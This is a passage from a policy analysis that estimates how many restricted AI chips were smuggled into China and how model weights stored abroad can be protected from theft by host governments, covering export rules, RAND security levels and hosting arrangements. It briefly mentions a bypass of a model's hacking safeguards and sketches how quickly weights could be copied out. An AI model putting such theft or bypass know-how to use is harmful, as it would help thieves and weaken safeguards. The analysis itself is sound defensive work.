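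Researchers who search for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government purchasing records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) had earlier found six shipments, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies.

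C4ADS's 50 shipments would contain only about 440 chips at the universities' average price of about $30,000 each. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its search would miss a server labeled "computer components". Since the method catches only traders careless or confident enough to name the chips on the form, its low total is weak evidence of the trade's size.

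### Estimates of the total

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

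Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. The first adds up chips allegedly diverted in cases from indictments and press investigations, discounts the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scales it up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The first gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Epoch AI averages the simulated results, with more weight on the first.

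The allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) account for almost 90 per cent of them, and neither case has produced a conviction. To allow for this, Epoch AI counts only half of the Super Micro servers in its low case and lets Megaspeed's contribution fall to zero. A firmer case, based on a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global, adds only 1,776 chips. Aperia's entry of about 10,000 H100s may be too high if it is based on the 917 servers, which would hold 7,336 chips even at eight each, though Aperia may also have sold other servers.

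The assumed detection rate matters even more. Suppose the known cases come to 150,000 H100-equivalents after discounts. If they are 25 per cent of the total, as in Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is 600,000. If they are 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million, and if they are 60 per cent, it is 250,000. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is easier or harder to detect than those crimes. Epoch AI's report also gives the top of its range as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.

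The market route avoids that assumption but relies on journalists who counted 70 to 100 sellers and spoke to far fewer. Sellers can advertise stock they don't have, and two sellers can offer the same servers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that server listings averaged about 1,200 chips each but called such data "patchy and likely unreliable". It estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

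Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. This agrees with the CNAS estimate, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS. An estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk also builds on the CNAS figure. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

The Information alleges that a single network of companies in China and Singapore moved around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, and it links Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India. For an earlier investigation, The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, who offered evidence of completed deals. Participants know things that customs officers don't, but they may exaggerate to impress a reporter or a customer.

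The price is plausible, at about $31,000 a chip, which is close to what the Chinese universities paid. The quantity is harder to fit with the other evidence, since 240,000 is over 100,000 more than Megaspeed's entire reported imports. Either other companies supplied much of the total or one of the figures is wrong. The Information also describes H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas Epoch AI thinks most of Megaspeed's missing chips are newer B200s. The two accounts may therefore be about largely different chips. If so, Epoch AI's April 2026 list of known cases is missing a very large one.

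| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | All chips physically smuggled to China | 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents (medians) |
| CNAS | 2024 | All chips physically smuggled to China | About 140,000 chips (median) |
| The Information | Several years | Chips that one network allegedly moved | About 240,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | Servers in China's records but not Malaysia's | $3.2 billion |
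| C4ADS | 2023–2025 | Shipments whose papers name restricted chips | $13.4 million |

The evidence indicates that at least tens of thousands of chips, and probably hundreds of thousands, have been smuggled. It does not settle whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It also does not show how the total divides among countries, so nobody can tell from these estimates how much Malaysia or Singapore let through.

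### How much Malaysia has seized

The two large airport seizures involved 102 servers, or 816 chips at eight chips to a server. That is about 0.12 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. The share is 0.28 per cent using the low end of Epoch AI's range and 0.05 per cent using the high end.

Dividing the 816 seized chips by the estimate of 660,000 does not give a seizure rate. Customs seized the chips at one airport in 2026, whereas the estimate covers every route into China up to the end of 2025. The 816 is also a number of chips, while the 660,000 is a measure of computing capacity. Using Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips instead raises the ratio to about 0.18 per cent.

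The figure of eight chips per server is an assumption. The October servers were worth RM1.65 million each and the June servers RM735,000, so the October servers may have held newer or more numerous chips. If each October server contained eight B200s, which have about 2.3 times the computing capacity of an H100, and the June servers held H100s, the 102 servers would equal about 1,120 H100s. That would be 0.17 per cent of the median, so the correction does not change the order of magnitude.

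If smugglers really lost only one server in a thousand, the risk would add about a tenth of one per cent to their costs and deter nobody. A trader would worry far more about fines and frozen assets. Singapore has seized or frozen property worth S$56 million, compared with S$32 million for the servers that Malaysia seized at the airport. Singapore has not reported a chip seizure of similar size.

But a small number of seizures can also mean that little was passing through. By 2026 Malaysia required permits, American prosecutors had broken up some large schemes, and Chinese companies could buy some H200s legally or rent chips abroad. Smugglers may also have moved to other countries. Any of these changes would reduce the number of servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport, even if its officers did their jobs well.

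An outsider would need to know how many shipments the officers opened to tell weak enforcement from light traffic. If they found 102 servers in a year by inspecting one in a hundred consignments at random, about 10,000 servers would have passed through, compared with about 400 if they inspected one in four. Malaysia has not published the number of inspections, and the finds were probably not random, since customs links them to a single syndicate. One lead could have produced all five cases, which would then be very weak evidence about other smugglers.

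## Evidence on model weights held abroad

Malaysian customs officers found 102 servers because servers are bulky and have to pass through an airport. Model weights can leave a country over a cable without passing through customs. Copying them leaves the original in place, so a data centre's inventory looks the same after a theft. The file has no serial number to match against a sales record, and every copy works as well as the first. Nobody can recall stolen weights, because a thief who returns one copy may have kept others. The centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands could not be recalled for the same reason.

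Weights are easier to protect than chips in one respect, because thousands of companies handle chips, while a developer can keep the weights of its best model at a few sites it chooses. The American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed about 30 experts about securing weights, also counts their size as an advantage, because a very large file is easier to notice when someone transfers it out.

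### How long a theft takes

DeepSeek-V3 is a large open model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has 671 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they fill 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying them takes

671 × 8 ÷ 10 ≈ 537 seconds

or about nine minutes. At 1 gigabit per second it takes an hour and a half.

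A developer can slow a thief by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights. Suppose these servers send customers 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, or only 0.4 megabytes per second. If the hardware allowed no more than this, stealing the weights file would take 19 days and use all the capacity, so customers would get no answers in the meantime. A thief who used a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice would need more than six months.

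RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. In the example, the limit works well against a remote hacker but does nothing against someone who can physically remove a drive.

The thief also needs chips, though not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers of eight chips each can hold a model of this size. Chip controls can limit how many people use a stolen model at once, but they can hardly stop a government from running it.

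### The rise and repeal of the weights control

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights under American export control for the first time (CSIS, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*). Its new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in 29 days. Exporting these weights, re-exporting them or transferring them within a foreign country required a licence (GAO).

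BIS also used a foreign direct product rule to extend the control to certain weights produced abroad. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* warned American cloud companies that a customer with a foreign parent could rent servers to train a controlled model, then export the finished weights to its parent's country. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to do this, or risk liability for helping to break the rules.

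The rule imposed its security requirements mainly as conditions on access to chips. In most countries, a data centre that wanted large numbers of advanced chips had to obtain pre-approved status and meet security standards. Those standards would also have helped protect any weights stored there. Some of them would have applied only from January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

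BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so we can't tell from its history whether such a control works. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told his staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The November 2026 rule removed the weights category (4E091), its foreign direct product rule and the pre-approved status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight.

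### What remains of the control

Commerce can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

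The department had lifted the short-lived order by 1 July, when access began to return (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Commerce often uses private letters of this kind to stop chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic cited powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. The legal basis is open to dispute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter required a licence for the models themselves, although BIS had said that potential access alone to controlled technology does not count as a release.

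Besides such letters, two kinds of control remain:

- BIS's restrictions on particular users and uses, which can cover unlisted items and so presumably cover weights.
- The licences for chips, including the November limit on remote access.

Neither sets a security standard for weights stored abroad. An American cloud company can apparently put a closed model's weights on a server in Abu Dhabi without a licence for them, unless the recipient or use is forbidden or the company has received a letter requiring one.

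The June order also gave foreign governments a reason to want copies of model weights in their own countries. RUSI argues that the order showed allied users could lose access to a frontier model overnight, and expects more governments to back models of their own. The ability to switch a model off from home is a safeguard for the United States, but a host government may see it as the main reason to ask for local weights.

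### What a host government can do

Most of the powers that a host government could use to protect weights would also help it take them.

| Power | Use for security | Use against security |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Warn the company about a risky employee | Steer an agent into the job |
| Policing | Arrest intruders and dishonest staff | Drop a case that leads to a state agency |
| Courts and regulators | Punish theft and preserve evidence | Order the company to hand over keys or admit officials |
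| Intelligence service | Expose foreign spies | Steal the weights, or let a friendly service do so |
| Control of the territory | Guard the site | Seize it |

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, including bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job and military takeover. In its ratings, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. But it warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for such operations on their own soil. The host government can threaten to cancel a technician's visa, so it doesn't have to recruit the technician as a foreign spy would.

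Vetting staff is especially difficult abroad. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most sensitive AI systems, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) doubt that private background checks are enough and suggest that companies may need government help. A company in Virginia can ask the American government, but in Abu Dhabi the government with the best records on local applicants is also one the company may need to guard against. Having American engineers run the servers would not fully solve this, because the site would still need guards, electricians and cleaners.

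A host state that copies model weights may want them for its own AI companies, whereas a state that tolerates chip smuggling usually earns money from someone else's purchase. RUSI names Falcon and ALLaM among the models that Middle Eastern countries have developed, so some people in the region would be able to use stolen weights.

Theft is also harder to discover. An audit can reveal that a server is missing, but a copied file may come to light only if the thief sells it, publishes it or talks. In the invented example from the theory section, the state enforced the controls only if the chance of discovery was at least one in six. The chance of discovering a stolen model could easily be lower, although the large penalty might still deter the host. If Washington concluded that the UAE had stolen an American model, the UAE's approved entities could hardly expect to keep receiving chips without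 a licence.

### Security levels

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with managed encryption keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security |
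| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Four layers, and limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers, and storage cut off from outside networks |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed on the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are informed guesses about what would work, since no company had built an SL5 system to test. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024.

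Progress since then has been mostly in planning. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks by states. The SL5 draft of March 2026 is part of an effort to ensure that, by 2028 or 2029, companies can reach the top level within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

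Under the draft, weights stay in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections, so the system could not serve a customer in Dubai. The design is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more for internal use than for sale. The best-protected models would probably stay at home, and those hosted abroad would have weaker protection because customers need to reach them.

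Developers also have reasons to spend too little on security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach and loses ground to rivals if it alone invests heavily. A developer comparing sites in Texas and Abu Dhabi would consider its own possible losses from a theft but would have less reason to consider the harm to the United States.

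### Four hosting arrangements

In the first arrangement, the weights stay in the United States and foreign customers use the model over the internet. The customers' country receives only the model's answers, so the developer needs to trust it very little. Distance is rarely a serious obstacle. A round trip through optical fibre between New York and Abu Dhabi, which are about 11,000 km apart, adds at least 110 milliseconds, while a long answer can take many seconds to generate.

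Some risk remains because a customer can collect many of a model's answers and train an imitation on them, which is known as distillation. The developer can limit the number of queries per account, but the customer can open more accounts. Help from the host government in identifying customers would be useful.

In the second arrangement, the developer or an American cloud company runs a data centre abroad and keeps readable weights there. The company is subject to American law and decides who has physical access to the servers. The developer must still trust the host country not to force its way in, pressure the staff or plant agents among them. The threat of losing future chips helps, but that penalty can be imposed only after a theft is discovered.

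The third arrangement tries to protect the weights even from whoever controls the building. It combines encryption with attestation, a way for a chip to prove what it is and which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip records which software it has loaded and signs that record with its key.
3. A computer at the developer's headquarters checks the signature and the software.
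4. If both are correct, it sends a key for decrypting the weights that only this chip can use.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and encrypts data again before it leaves.

The building's operator then has a file it can't read, and the developer can withhold the key the next time the server starts. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach as the next step, although it was not ready for regular use in 2024.

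It still has gaps, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's ordinary processor for part of the protection. Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data. A host state could take a server to a laboratory and work on it for months, so the developer has to trust that the host won't do this or lacks the skill to. This requires much less trust than the second arrangement, and a developer can use the two together.

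In the fourth arrangement, a local company receives readable weights and runs the model itself. Only a contract and the host country's law protect the weights. This resembles the promises of peaceful use in nuclear agreements, except that there are no inspectors to account for the weights as there are for nuclear material.

| Arrangement | What the developer must trust the host not to do | Can the developer switch the model off? |
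|---|---|---|
| Weights at home, served remotely | Shelter large-scale imitation, or block the service | Yes |
| Data centre abroad under American management | Force entry, pressure staff or plant agents | Yes, unless the host seizes the site |
| Encrypted weights on attested chips | Break into the hardware | Yes, by withholding keys at the next start |
| Host's law | Take the weights, or let a local company pass them on | Only if the local company agrees |

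For a host with partly shared interests, the first arrangement is the safest, and the third is the best compromise if the host insists on local servers. The fourth makes sense only if the developer could accept losing the model.

### Known leaks and the terms in the Gulf

No host government is publicly known to have taken an American company's closed weights from a data centre on its territory, or to have helped another state do so. That is weak evidence of good behaviour. RAND's interviewees said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never been disclosed by the victim or the attacker. Companies may also have kept few of their most valuable models in countries that would want to steal them.

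The known leaks happened in other ways. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The reports it cites concern Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to selected researchers, and an employee of an early Mistral customer leaked the Mistral model. Both leaks resemble the fourth arrangement, in which a developer gives the recipient the file and relies on them to keep it private.

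Two other incidents involved no reported theft of weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. That access did not necessarily let the group copy the weights. Still, outsiders got in through a contractor in peacetime, which is a warning about any site where a government can put pressure on every contractor.

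The public terms for the Gulf contain little about model weights. Microsoft and G42 have not published the text of their 2024 assurance agreement, and the summary of the UAE's May 2025 commitments refers only to American technology in general. BIS's licence exemption for the UAE's approved entities covers chips and sets no security standard for the models that run on them. An outsider can't tell from these documents which of the four arrangements protects an American model in Abu Dhabi.

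Developers could collect better evidence without waiting for a theft. RAND's security level 4 (SL4) requires companies to regularly try to steal their own weights, and SL3 includes decoys to attract intruders. A cloud company could store a worthless file labelled as a new model at a Gulf site and record who tried to open or copy it. An attempt would be informative, but the lack of one would not prove that the local service was honest, since it might have recognised the decoy.

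### How long protection matters

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lag about four months behind closed ones. If a thief copies a closed model on the day of its release, anyone may be able to download a similarly capable model four months later. A theft three months after release gives the thief a lead of only about one month. By this measure, stolen weights lose their value much faster than smuggled chips, which can train and run new models for years.

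The short lag also makes punishment less useful. Most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years, according to RAND, so by the time Washington had evidence against a host, the stolen model would usually be out of date. A penalty could still deter the next theft, but it could undo little of the damage. For weights, choosing a safe arrangement at the start makes more sense than relying on inspections afterwards.

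The four-month gap is an average for general ability, and it can understate what a thief gains. RUSI writes that the gap in hacking ability has narrowed sharply, but that closed models are still better at the most difficult kinds of exploitation. A thief who takes a model before its release also gains the time until the release. If the model can speed up AI research, using it for a few months might produce a longer lead. A spy service that copies every new model from the same data centre keeps up with the frontier for as long as nobody notices.

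The lag between closed and open models could also grow if developers stopped publishing strong open models, and a closed model would then remain worth stealing for longer. As long as developers keep publishing them, protecting weights can delay the spread of a given ability by only a few months, even if the host fully complies.

Know-how may stay useful for longer than any single model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods for building better AI systems are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation, which encrypted chips can't prevent. A host could learn much more from a foreign data centre where researchers develop new models than from one that only runs finished models, because the latter needs few people who know these methods.
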